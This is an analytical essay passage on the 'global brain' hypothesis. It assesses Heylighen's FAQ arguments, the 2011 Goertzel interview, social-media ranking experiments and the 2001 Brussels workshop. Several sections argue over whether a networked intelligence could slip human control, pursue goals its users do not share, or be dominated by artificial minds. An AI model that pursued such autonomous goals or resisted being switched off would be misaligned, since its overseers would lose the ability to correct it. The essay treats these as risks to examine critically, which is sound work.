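Artificial intelligence had by then a 40-year history of unfulfilled promises, so Heylighen and Bollen had to explain why their plan would do better. Their main answer was that AI programs had lacked common sense. Intelligent behaviour requires an enormous number of everyday facts, which programmers had tried to enter by hand as precise rules. The best-known attempt was Cyc, led by the AI pioneer Douglas Lenat. Heylighen wrote in 2001 that Cyc had taken thousands of person-years and still not achieved its aims.

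He illustrated the problem with the sentence "He saw the seagulls sitting on the bank." A reader knows at once that this is a riverbank, but it is hard to write a rule for reaching that conclusion. Seagulls are not always near rivers, and a bird outside a financial institution may well be a seagull. People rely instead on a vague association of seagulls with water. Nobody could enter all such associations by hand, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible ones.

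Heylighen and Bollen argued that the web removed this bottleneck because millions of users were adding knowledge to it in parallel. Links between pages could also be as vague as human associations, and nobody had to turn them into formal logic.

By 2001 Heylighen had two ways to extract the associations. One was to learn from users' choices, as in the noun experiment. The other was to count words in web pages:

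association of i with j = (number of texts containing both i and j) / (number of texts containing i)

He tried this with figures from Google. The association of "penguin" with "ice" was 0.066, meaning that about one in fifteen pages mentioning penguins also mentioned ice. The association of "ice" with "penguin" was only 0.010, because people have many other reasons to write about ice. "Penguin" with "sand" scored 0.009. With a large table of such numbers, activation could spread from "seagull" to "water" and "river", and the program would choose the riverbank.

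The plan explained where the knowledge would come from better than it explained how a machine would use it. A person can learn about dogs by reading a page about them, but the 1996 model treats that page mainly as a node with keywords and links. The web could find the page while capturing very little of its meaning. The bottleneck in acquiring knowledge disappeared partly because people were still doing the reading.

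That was consistent with the group's stated aim. Principia Cybernetica Web contrasts AI, which tries to build an independently intelligent system, with "IA", or intelligence amplification, which enhances the intelligence that people and groups already have. The contrast fits the learning level but is hard to maintain at the top level, because a web that draws its own conclusions from data and decides whom to question does more than amplify its users' intelligence. The same FAQ suggests that an agent might learn to think so much like its user that it could carry on after the user's death as a kind of immortal "ghost".

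### Heylighen's own verdict in 2011

In a 2011 interview with Goertzel, published on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, Heylighen named wikis, recommendation systems and smartphones as the technologies doing most to advance the global brain. He said he had more or less forecast recommendation systems and smartphones in 1996 but had missed wikis, which seemed "pretty obvious" in hindsight. He had also expected AI-style reasoning over labelled links, now known as the semantic web, but it had so far had little impact.

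The claim about recommendation systems is fair but less impressive than it sounds, because researchers had already built some for online discussions and music by 1995. Recommendation systems also work somewhat differently from the learning web. Principia Cybernetica Web describes collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar tastes have liked, as a simpler and more static version of the group's method. The learning web was meant to follow what a user wanted at that moment, which might change within an hour.

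The bigger difference is who runs them. In 2000 the FAQ described a central database of links as probably only a short-term solution, but recommendation systems were developed by companies that kept their data and algorithms private. Heylighen told Goertzel that this secrecy was a major obstacle to a true global brain. Outsiders could not tell whether Google or Amazon ranked an item higher because somebody had paid for it. He also strongly suspected that YouTube's recommendations could be much more efficient, but he couldn't show this without knowing how they worked.

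Gotts, a researcher in Aberdeen, had pointed to this kind of problem in 2002, in a review of a later paper by Heylighen on the same ideas. Gotts praised the paper but noted that it left out the people who would try to distort the system's results, since many site owners want as many visitors as possible. It also left out the struggle for economic and political control of the web. Both omissions are serious. If use strengthens links, a site owner can write a program that clicks on them.

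The smartphone forecast holds up better. In their 1996 paper, Heylighen and Bollen predicted that wireless and portable devices would give people constant access to the network wherever they were. In 2011 Heylighen added that a phone could also send the network information about its user's surroundings, so that someone in front of an opera house could ask who designed it. He did not include brain interfaces among the three technologies he named.

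Oddly, Heylighen overlooked wikis, even though he had spent years editing a collaborative website. This is probably because his plan focused on what a network could learn from people without any effort on their part, while Wikipedia depends on people deliberately writing and correcting articles. Heylighen put the English edition at over three million articles by 2010.

Heylighen and Goertzel explained the semantic web's disappointing results differently. Goertzel thought that authors had no reason to label their pages until many others had done so. Heylighen partly agreed, but added that the world does not fit into strict categories. Formal labels work for addresses and telephone numbers, but an ordinary database handles those almost as well. They work much worse for professions, which keep appearing, merging and disappearing. Heylighen's explanation is more fundamental, because the difficulty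 would remain even if every author had been paid to add labels. His objection also applies to the 1996 paper, which criticised AI for requiring formal rules and then relied on labelled links for the most complex questions.

### Language models as a test of the plan

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, to predict the next piece of text. The success of these models is the best evidence so far for the knowledge-bottleneck argument. Nobody had to enter common sense into them rule by rule, as the Cyc team tried to do with its system, because people had already put a great deal of it on the web for other reasons.

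Heylighen's 2001 paper came closest to this approach. It defined a word's meaning by its associations with other words, and used the preceding words to help interpret the next one. Words further back would count for less, perhaps half as much at each step. Language models also use the preceding words, but they learn which ones matter, so a name from several pages earlier can count for more than the word just before. They can write new text, whereas Heylighen's table of associations could only help choose between existing meanings or documents.

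The plan was much less accurate about where the intelligence would be. Heylighen and Bollen put it in the web's links, which everybody's browsing would constantly adjust. In a language model, it is in numerical weights set by training, mainly on the text of pages rather than the links between them. A trained model can discuss the dog and the mirror without any connection to the web. Agents based on language models search the web, read many pages and combine the results, much as the 1996 agents were meant to. But they don't normally strengthen the links between the pages they find useful, so their browsing doesn't improve the web.

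Heylighen and Goertzel had argued about this in the IEET interview. Heylighen thought the knowledge on the internet mattered more than any local artificial general intelligence, which could not solve many real-life problems without it. He thought that whether the program ran on a few computers or across the whole internet was only a question of hardware. He suspected that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, was also useful mostly because of the data behind it. Goertzel agreed about Watson, but expected a real general intelligence to use the web's knowledge in its own thinking and come up with ideas unlike anything it had read.

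Language models support Heylighen's view of the data's value, since they could not exist in their present form without it. But they also do far more than match questions to stored answers, which supports Goertzel's view of the thinking. Heylighen also rejected the idea that super-intelligent, autonomous computers would emerge soon, a position that looks much harder to defend in 2026 than in 2011.

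Language models also make it harder to separate amplifying human intelligence from building an independent one. A programmer who asks a model to explain some code is amplifying their own intelligence, but the same model can write the code alone. Schneider (2024) combines the two approaches in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. She argues that increasingly intelligent AI systems, starting with language models, will connect people, cloud platforms and internet-connected devices into one or more global brains. Heylighen and Bollen expected intelligence to come from the connections, whereas Schneider's global brains would include machines that are already intelligent. The resulting networks would also evolve goals.

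## Why the group thought the network would stay under human control

A network that evolves goals, as Schneider expects, could pursue aims its users don't share. Heylighen thought in 2000 that this danger was small. He gave his reasons in about a dozen short answers in the FAQ, using some material from Turchin, Joslyn and the futurist Jerome Glenn, and warned that other members of the mailing list might not agree with everything he wrote.

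### Switching it off

On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen argued that the global brain could not suddenly stop obeying people, because it could not exist without them. Its intelligence came from what they did, and if they all stopped using it, it would no longer exist.

This is true of everybody together, but no single user has that power. Suppose each person gains 10 from using the network but loses 12 from its existence, through worse politics or lost privacy, whether they use it or not. Everybody would be better off by 2 if the network disappeared. But a person who leaves alone gives up the 10 and still loses the 12, so nobody leaves. Economists call this a collective action problem.

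Heylighen acknowledged that leaving would be hard. The FAQ predicts that few people will resist the benefits of belonging. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) accepts that hermits and monasteries could stay outside if they did no harm, but argues that a country that left would lose access to products, technology and information, as North Korea had. Even a large rival bloc would fall behind and have to open up, as the communist countries did. Fast communication also pushes everyone towards a single standard, because people tend to choose whatever they encounter most often. Heylighen concluded that probably only a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact could stop the global superorganism from developing. If he is right, the users' power to switch off its brain has little practical value.

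The argument works better for a single service than for the network as a whole. The fear of losing customers restrains companies, and users did leave MySpace for Facebook, but they only moved to another part of the same network.

### Goals like a market's

Heylighen compared the global brain to a market and expected its goals to come from its users. It would serve minority tastes as well as common ones, finding early jazz for one person and baroque music for another.

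Heylighen had worked out this comparison using the psychologist William Powers's description of living things as control systems, which act to reduce the gap between what they perceive and what they are aiming for. In a market, the aim is to meet demand, the price measures the gap between demand and supply, and production is the action that closes it. If umbrellas run short, their price rises, manufacturers make more of them, and the price comes down again. This shows that a system can have effective control without anyone in charge, which Heylighen's argument about the global brain required.

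The FAQ defines demand as what the public collectively desires, but in a market, demand is desire backed by money. A person with $100 to spend counts for as much as 100 people with $1 each, and a person with no money doesn't count at all, so a system that follows demand doesn't necessarily serve everybody.

Heylighen's partial answer was that the network could learn the value of many things that have no price from people's links and choices. Google's PageRank algorithm similarly ranks a page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it. A poor person's click can count as much as a rich person's. But people who spend all day online click far more than those who rarely go online, and a company funded by advertising has to please its advertisers as well as its users.

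People's choices as customers can also work against what they want as citizens. According to the FAQ, the global brain will lead people towards cleaner products if the public wants less pollution. But the FAQ also lists pollution, inequality, and booms and busts as side effects of markets. Drivers who want clean air may still buy the cheaper, dirtier car because one car makes almost no difference to the air, and a network that learned from their purchases would recommend that car.

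Heylighen accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that the global brain, like a market, would sometimes react in ways that nobody had predicted or wanted, and that people might then have to change its standards or build safeguards into its algorithms. In the 2007 paper he explained why markets need a government to correct them from outside, and added that nobody can replace the global market the way voters can replace a government that fails. This is a problem for the analogy, because a global brain that resembled a market would be just as hard to replace.

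### Advice that people can ignore

Heylighen expected people to follow most of the intelligent web's advice gladly, because it would draw on far more experience than they had. In the 2011 interview on the IEET website, he told Goertzel that the global brain would give people as much freedom as they wanted. He compared it to a search engine, which returns an ordered list and lets users take the first result or scroll down as far as they like. If the order influenced them unconsciously, he said, that was only because they had not made the effort to think about it.

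Goertzel answered that nobody has time to become conscious of every influence. He also thought the source of the influence mattered. People influenced by a well-organised system with its own intentions might feel as free as people in a fairly chaotic environment, but they would in some sense be less free.

Heylighen replied that ordinary culture is much less chaotic than it looks. It determines which side of the road people drive on, what disgusts them and nearly everything they believe, and hardly anyone notices. He argued that the global brain's suggestions would be more explicit, so people could examine the reasons for a suggestion and reject it. He had been questioning his own assumptions since he was 14, including whether 1 + 1 = 2, and had little fear of becoming the global brain's "unwitting slave".

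Goertzel pointed out that both of them had grown up before the network was so prominent, and that a society dominated by it might produce fewer people who question things. This objection is hard to answer because Heylighen assumed that people already know what they want when the advice arrives. If the advice changes what they want, a network that satisfies its users perfectly may still be steering them.

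Researchers have since tested this on social media feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed the newest posts from accounts the user followed, while the algorithmic feed reordered these posts and added others from accounts the user did not follow.

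About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. The experiment tested the effect of turning the algorithm on for this group and off for the rest. The table gives the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
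| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The last row suggests why. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, on the chronological feed, this group would have seen 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off would therefore still see posts from accounts they had followed because of it.

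The experiment has limits. People had chosen their original feeds, so those who started on the chronological one may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The results also come from one platform and may depend on its owner's preferences.

Researchers have also found that rankings can change how people feel about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days with no changes, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed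 for some participants and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer of the posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. Both effects were only just statistically significant.

About 74% of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. That figure includes the control groups, whose feeds stayed the same, so it overstates how well the change was hidden. Still, it's hard for people to ignore altered advice when they don't know about the change.

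Defenders of the global brain can reply that if a ranking has bad effects, people can change it. The best evidence for this is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election, with 9,386 participants. Some of the algorithms promoted posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X, so a healthier ranking need not ruin a platform's business.

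The improvement was small, and Stray and colleagues could not change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. The algorithm that added news was among the best at reducing hostility but among the worst for users' experience, so a system that just gave people what they liked might never have chosen it. The researchers and a panel of judges chose the algorithms, a process closer to regulation than to a market.

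Stray and colleagues also recall earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on political attitudes from restoring a chronological feed, removing reshared posts or showing fewer like-minded sources. Meta's algorithms may have had little political influence, or they may have already influenced users before the experiments began, as the results from X suggest. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can't distinguish between the two.

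Rankings did steer people in these experiments, though not very far over a few weeks or months. But a platform can give all its users the same small push at once, in a direction its owner chooses.

Heylighen's main safeguard against this was to have the global brain explain its recommendations. The FAQ admits that the full reasons for a recommendation would be too long for anyone to grasp, but he expected the global brain to pick out the most important ones. Goertzel doubted that this would happen while companies ran the technology, since Google does not want to reveal how it ranks pages. He thought that most people didn't care, and that the few who would make good use of an explanation were mainly marketers who wanted to move up the rankings. Heylighen also objected to this secrecy and offered Wikipedia as a model of openness, but Wikipedia's example gives Google no reason to reveal its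 methods.

### Privacy and conformity

A web that learns from its users has to monitor what they do. Heylighen argued that its algorithms only need data on how often people do certain things, not on who does them. They could detect that most visitors to the *Playboy* website also visit *Penthouse* without using any visitor's name. He called for a standard that would hide users' identities from web servers, much as digital cash lets a shop confirm a payment without tracing the payer. Each person's profile of preferences would stay on their own computer. He admitted that no such standard existed and that many firms were already collecting data about their users.

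The proposal was sensible, but it would work only if firms that profit from personal data cooperated. Removing names also protects people less than one might expect. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and within days *The New York Times* identified one of them from her searches.

Another common fear was that the global brain would turn people into something like the Borg, the *Star Trek* cyborgs who share a single mind. Heylighen replied that such uniformity would make the global brain stupid. Even an ant colony starves if every ant follows the existing trails, because none finds new food when the old supply runs out. He thought that links adapted to each community would let members of even the most eccentric minorities find one another. His examples included Trotskyites, researchers in quantum gravity and followers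 of the Heaven's Gate cult.

The cult is a strange example, since 39 of its members had killed themselves together in 1997. The example shows how a network can make society more varied while the people within each group become more alike. Heylighen did acknowledge elsewhere in the FAQ that people could use the global brain to start a hate group or learn to build a bomb, and he left decisions about restrictions to politics.

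By 2011 Goertzel saw evidence for both sides. The internet had allowed people who converse in Lojban, a language built on formal logic, to form a community, which had not been practical before. But the most popular topics on Twitter made him think of a "collective imbecilic mind". He suspected that the global brain might give more freedom to the few people who wanted it and discourage nearly everyone else from wanting it.

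### Rules for the whole network

Heylighen's abstract for the Global Brain Group's July 2001 workshop in Brussels, posted on Principia Cybernetica Web, argues that society needs a global brain to control it. As people and organisations specialise, they depend more on one another. Better transport and communication reduce what he called friction, so goods, money and information move faster. This makes people richer, but it also overloads them with information and lets a disturbance in one place spread much further. With little friction, a small fluctuation can reinforce itself until it becomes a catastrophe, such as a financial collapse or an epidemic.

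Heylighen concluded that society needs control at the global level, much as an animal needs a central nervous system. He thought most of this control would emerge from the bottom up, but that the hardest problems also required top-down agreements. His examples were the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the World Trade Organization and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The argument about friction is convincing, but it weakens two of the FAQ's reassurances. A system that only gives advice can't stop a bank run, so the global brain would need the power to make people comply. It would also become harder to switch off, because people who relied on it to prevent epidemics and financial crashes would risk both by shutting it down.

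So it matters who writes the rules. The FAQ suggests a supranational body that represents all users, modelled on the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. But the consortium's members are organisations, many of them companies, and it can't force anyone to adopt its standards. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar weakness. The United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, had rejected it in March 2001, four months before the workshop.

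Heylighen did not expect common rules to reduce freedom. Drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to use, but can then travel quickly and safely. The same rules would apply to everyone, so governments and corporations would lose power over ordinary users. The comparison with traffic rules suits technical standards, because few people care which side they drive on as long as everyone uses the same one. It works much less well for limits on carbon emissions or free speech, because some people lose far more from those limits than others do.

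At the workshop, Vladimir Mokiy of the Informological Institute in Moscow warned that the global brain had no shared ethics to guide it. Heylighen later argued that people everywhere already agree on basic values such as health, friendship, safety and freedom, and differ mainly in how to put them into practice. This is probably true, but most political conflict is about practice. Two people who value safety and freedom can still disagree about whether the police should read everyone's email. Heylighen had earlier been less confident. Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* summarises his 1995 paper with Campbell as finding serious obstacles to further integration.

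He also rejected the comparison with totalitarian states, because the Soviet economy ran on commands from the top, with little regard for their effects, while the global brain would constantly adjust to feedback from its users. This explains why the global brain might be more efficient than Soviet planning, but not why it would be more free. A government can also use feedback to control its citizens, and a network that records what everybody reads and buys would provide far more of it than Soviet planners had.

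### The reply to Bill Joy

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might drive humanity to extinction. According to the FAQ, scenarios in which artificial creatures escape control and destroy humanity are groundless from the global brain perspective, since the global brain is meant to complement people, not replace them.

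This reply rests on an argument from evolution, which tends to keep and build on whatever helps survival. The human brain is the result of millions of years of trial and error, so the future would belong to those who extend their brains, not to those who replace them with computer hardware. "Something plus brain" would always be greater than the something alone, so control would always remain in human hands, though humanity might still destroy itself.

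Joy was worried about what anyone might build, so the intentions of global brain researchers don't address his concern. The evolutionary argument also has problems, because evolution discards a great deal, including the eyes of fish that live in dark caves. And adding a brain to a machine helps only if the brain's contribution outweighs the drawbacks of including it, just as adding a horse helps a plough but not a tractor.

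The most serious problem comes from the group's own theory. In a metasystem transition, the old parts survive but lose control, as single cells did when they became parts of bodies that regulate their division and death. If the global brain is the next transition, as the FAQ says, human brains might well survive as its components, but the theory gives no reason to think they would stay in control.

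Heylighen came closer to Joy's concern in his answer about consciousness. He wrote that if people gave the intelligent web the ability to monitor and improve itself, they would have to make sure it didn't develop in unwanted ways, and that humanity would first have to become more aware of the dangers. He didn't say what precautions to take, and the warning is hard to reconcile with his assurance that humans will always remain in control.

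Most of the FAQ's safety case is about how people can govern a system they share and correct it when it goes wrong. Much less of it covers an autonomous program that arises within the network. Such a program might keep running after people stopped using the network, and its goals would not have to come from what users demanded. It could also act without waiting for anyone to take its advice.

In the IEET interview, Goertzel predicted that artificial minds would dominate the global brain and eventually outgrow its human part, though he saw no clear reason why this had to destroy humanity. Heylighen's reply that such a mind would still need the internet's knowledge does not remove the danger, because a program can depend on people's knowledge without doing what they want. According to the abstracts on Principia Cybernetica Web, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already argued at the 2001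 workshop that people would need to design the values of intelligent machines.

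## Could the internet become intelligent without a designer?

In 1993, Vinge allowed for the possibility that a mind might arise by accident, in which case nobody could design its values. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake", large networks and their users might "wake up" together, people might connect so closely to computers that each pair counted as one superhuman mind, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

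He gave the network route only one sentence in the list, but he took it seriously. He classed it as intelligence amplification, which he thought was probably much easier than pure AI because humans already have the hardest parts of intelligence. Using the internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing faster than the other amplification projects he suggested, and he thought it might lead to the Singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups. He believed the computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity if their administrators had not been able to ask its "group mind" for help.

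Usenet is a good example of collective intelligence, but its users did all the thinking. Vinge did not explain how such a network might itself become intelligent.

### Two disputes in Brussels

The Global Brain Group took up this question at its first workshop, at the Free University of Brussels from 3 to 5 July 2001. In *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (Global Brain Workshop, 2001), the organisers limited attendance to 30 people and said they hoped to agree on a definition of the global brain before a much larger conference in Silicon Valley the next summer. They asked for talks about systems whose intelligence was spread over many components rather than concentrated in a few. The programme still included Goertzel's plan for an AI program at the core of the internet and Hibbard's argument that machines would dominate the network.

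In the IEET interview ten years later, Goertzel recalled two main disagreements. Some participants thought the global brain already existed in roughly its final form, while others expected a dramatic transition to something much stronger. They also disagreed about whether it would arise spontaneously from ordinary technological and social activity or whether a particular group would have to engineer it.

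Heylighen told Goertzel that he was "nicely in the middle" on both questions. He thought the global brain already existed in essence but still had spectacular surprises in store, and that it would owe something both to many "relatively clueless people" and to visionaries such as Goertzel and himself. This position may be sensible, but it is hard to imagine what could prove it wrong. The people who expected a sudden, spontaneous transition made a more definite claim, and de Rosnay proposed a mechanism for it.

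### Buttons and threads

De Rosnay borrowed his argument from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who had used it to explain how life might have begun. Kauffman imagined scattering many buttons on the floor and tying random pairs together with thread. At first, picking up one button lifts only a few others. But once there are more than half as many threads as buttons, a giant cluster forms and grows very quickly. In his abstract on Principia Cybernetica Web, de Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links.

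Let c be the average number of threads attached to a button. Each thread has two ends, so c is twice the ratio of threads to buttons, and the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to c = 1. Let S be the share of buttons in the giant cluster.

A button is outside the cluster only if none of its threads leads into it. With n buttons, the chance of a thread between any two of them is about c/n. The chance that a particular other button is in the cluster and has a thread to ours is therefore cS/n, and the chance that this is true of none of them is

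(1 − cS/n)ⁿ ≈ exp(−cS)

This must equal 1 − S, the share of buttons outside the cluster, which gives

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 is always a solution. If c is 1 or less, it is the only one, because 1 − exp(−cS) is smaller than cS for any positive S. If c is greater than 1, there is a second solution, which is the size of the giant cluster.

| Threads per button | c | Share of buttons in the giant cluster |
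| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |

De Rosnay estimated that 400 million people used the internet of 2001, which ran on 170 million host computers. He put the average at 50 links per site, counting bookmarks and email addresses. He wrote that new properties would "certainly emerge". He expected that a network with 2 billion users, 800 million computers and 500 links per site would probably become a new form of "macrolife" that gradually became conscious of its own existence.

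The model doesn't support this forecast. Fifty links per site is a hundred times the threshold, and at that density the expected number of the 170 million computers outside the cluster is practically zero. Increasing the links to 500 changes nothing, because everything is already in the cluster and the model has no second threshold. The web passed the only threshold when it had one link for every two pages, which must have been very early in its history. If passing it were enough for consciousness, the web would have been conscious long before the workshop.

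Being in the giant cluster also means only that a path exists to every other part of it. A city's streets are connected in this way too, but they aren't intelligent. A brain probably needs its parts to be connected, but de Rosnay's argument holds only if connection is enough to produce intelligence. The internet passed 2 billion users around 2010, with no sign of macrolife.

### How connected the web was

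Web links also differ from threads because they have a direction and authors don't place them at random. *Graph structure in the web* (Broder, Kumar and colleagues, 2000) analysed 203 million pages and 1,466 million links that the search engine AltaVista had collected in May 1999. With link direction ignored, 91% of the pages were in one cluster. Kauffman's model also produces one large cluster, but with about seven links per page it would leave out only about a hundred pages. The actual cluster left out 17 million, though some of these may only have looked isolated because AltaVista had missed links.

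The direction of links made a much bigger difference. Only 28% of the pages formed a core in which a reader could get from any page to any other by following links. *Graph Structure in the Web — Revisited* (Meusel, Vigna and colleagues, 2014) repeated the analysis on 3.5 billion pages collected in 2012.

| Type of page | 1999 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the core | 28% | 51% |
| Has a path into the core but none from it | 21% | 32% |
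| Has a path from the core but none into it | 21% | 6% |
| In side branches | 22% | 5% |
| Disconnected | 8% | 6% |

In 1999, a path of links led from one randomly chosen web page to another only 24% of the time, and following it took 16 clicks on average. By 2012, a path existed 48% of the time and took 13 clicks on average. For comparison, Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, estimated that a signal can get from any neuron in the human cortex to any other by crossing at most three to five synapses.

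These measurements matter for Heylighen and Bollen's plan because activation flows only forward along links. A search that started on a company website with no links to other sites would never leave it. The symmetry rule from the noun experiment would have helped, but somebody would have had to build it into the web.

Meusel and colleagues warned that the size of each part depends heavily on how the crawler collects pages, so the table is not a clean comparison of two dates. But they were confident that the web had become denser. Links per page had risen about fivefold, possibly because more sites used content management systems, which assemble pages from templates. A template that puts the same menu of 20 links on 10,000 pages adds 200,000 links but almost no knowledge, so the number of links is a poor measure of progress towards a brain.

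### Conferences as binding events

Mayer-Kress thought that timing mattered as well as connection. He and Barczys compared a user at a workstation to a neuron, and a message between users to a signal between neurons. Some neurons in the visual system respond to an object's orientation and others to its movement. According to a hypothesis that Mayer-Kress and Barczys drew on, the brain combines these features into the perception of, say, a moving train when the neurons fire in step for about a tenth of a second. They predicted that brief periods of synchronous activity would also appear in the network as the global brain developed.

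At the workshop, Mayer-Kress proposed that conferences were binding events of this kind, since they bring many people together to communicate intensively about one topic. The largest conferences had about 10,000 participants, and he thought electronic tools might eventually extend this interaction to 10 billion.

In *Conferences with Internet Web-Casting as Binding Events in a Global Brain* (2003), Das, Mayer-Kress and colleagues looked for evidence of a global brain in the traffic to conference recordings posted online by the weekly newsletter *Complexity Digest*. For some conferences, accesses fell to less than half their peak after one week and less than a tenth after about five. The researchers compared one such curve with how neurons in the olfactory bulb respond to a stimulus, found the two alike, and concluded that conferences bind the global brain together over a few weeks.

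This is weak evidence, because interest in almost anything new, including pop songs and newspaper stories, rises quickly and then fades. Download figures can't measure whether listeners combined what they heard into anything. A better test would be whether papers written after a conference combined ideas from fields that had been separate.

Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues, in *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain*, also defended 10 billion as the critical number of components for both a brain and a global brain. Heylighen had objected that the human brain has about ten times as many neurons. They replied that a factor of ten does not matter in such theories, that many neurons are not involved in thinking, and that faster communication could reduce the number required. All of this may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. If a network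 of that size shows no sign of a mind, the theory's defenders can always say that the threshold is a little higher or that the network is too slow.

### How anyone would know

It is also unclear what "waking up" would mean for a network. In the IEET interview, Heylighen divided consciousness into subjective experience, awareness and self-reflection, and thought none of them posed a great difficulty for the global brain.

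He described subjective experience as a shifting pattern of expectations based on past associations, and compared it to the Amazon recommendations that update after every choice a customer makes. He explained awareness using global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts one difficult problem at a time to all its specialised parts. He saw no particular reason why the network would need such a bottleneck, because billions of people and computers can work on many problems at once. It would only have to alert everybody to something like a pandemic. He saw his discussion with Goertzel as an example of the network's self-reflection, since they were both parts of it and were discussing how it worked and how to improve it.

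By these standards the internet was already partly conscious in 2011. But the standard for self-reflection is so low that any company whose staff meet to discuss the company would pass it. Goertzel made a better objection to the point about awareness, which was that the network of the time did not deliberately try to solve problems far too hard for any individual, and that if it began to, it might need a workspace after all.

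Heylighen also thought it hopeless to measure how intelligent the network was. A hedgehog can solve some problems that a magpie can't, and vice versa, so they can't be ranked by a single number. Goertzel mentioned the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as a weighted average of performance over all possible problems, but he agreed that the ranking then depends on the weights.

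Measuring performance on one task is much easier, and Craig Kaplan, the head of iQ, did so for the workshop. His system traded stocks based on the collective intelligence of its participants. Over 11 trading days, it outperformed the Nasdaq index by 12.4%, the S&P 500 by 5.7% and the Dow Jones by 2.3%, and it did better when more people took part. Eleven days is much too short to rule out luck, as Kaplan partly acknowledged by calling for longer tests. Kaplan had also designed the system that combined the participants' intelligence, so it did not combine by itself.

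### Only one internet

Bruce Edmonds, of the Centre for Policy Modelling at Manchester Metropolitan University, argued at the workshop that the internet as a whole could not become a brain, however sophisticated its interactions. Animals evolved brains because brains helped the animals that had them. This kind of evolution needs units that copy themselves, vary, and survive or die out depending on how well they do. There is only one internet, and it has no offspring or rivals, so selection cannot favour a slightly better brain over a slightly worse one.

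Edmonds thinks parts of the internet could still become brains if they turned into distinct units that copied themselves reliably. Users' need for information would probably drive the units' evolution. The units would have to become quite complex before the benefits of a brain justified the resources it used.

The objection is a serious problem for Heylighen and Campbell's 1995 theory of cooperation, in which cooperative groups grow by outcompeting other groups, because a single group that covers the whole planet has no others left to outcompete.

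Edmonds pointed out that when individuals evolve separately within a community, they can improve their own position at a small cost to the whole, but when the whole evolves as a unit, evolution sacrifices the individuals to some extent, as it does with the cells of a body. If the internet can't evolve as a unit, evolution won't sacrifice its users in this way.

Edmonds doubted engineering more than the other speakers who rejected a spontaneous awakening. He thought designing processes to make the whole internet intelligent would probably produce only a computer, and recommended less detailed design and more evolution. Judging by language models, he was partly right. Nobody specifies their weights by hand, and as separate systems that users adopt or abandon, they resemble the intelligent parts he envisioned more than an awakened whole. But companies train them on purpose, and they don't copy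 themselves and evolve in the way he described.

### Agents that didn't bother to be intelligent

A simulation by Goertzel, Yuri Macklakov and Vladimir Red'ko, also presented at the workshop, shows why evolution may not produce intelligence even when the ingredients are available. It modelled a population of software agents evolving on the internet. The agents could communicate in three ways, learn with neural networks, exchange information with their friends and mate. They found food by solving tasks.

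When food was plentiful, the agents evolved to spend 80% of their time mating and 20% solving tasks. When it was scarce, they combined this routine with random search. They did not use their more intelligent options in either case. They had evolved the simplest behaviour that worked, which fits Edmonds's point that a brain has to be useful enough to justify the resources it uses.

These were only the first simulations with the program, and a harder environment might have rewarded intelligence. Red'ko also worked on a more successful model at about the same time, which he and Burtsev described in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*. Its simple agents needed energy and had to reproduce in a world with patches of grass, and their behaviour became purposeful as they evolved. But the researchers had given each agent's neural network special inputs for its motivations,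 so they had designed an important part of the result.

### Whether emergence explains anything

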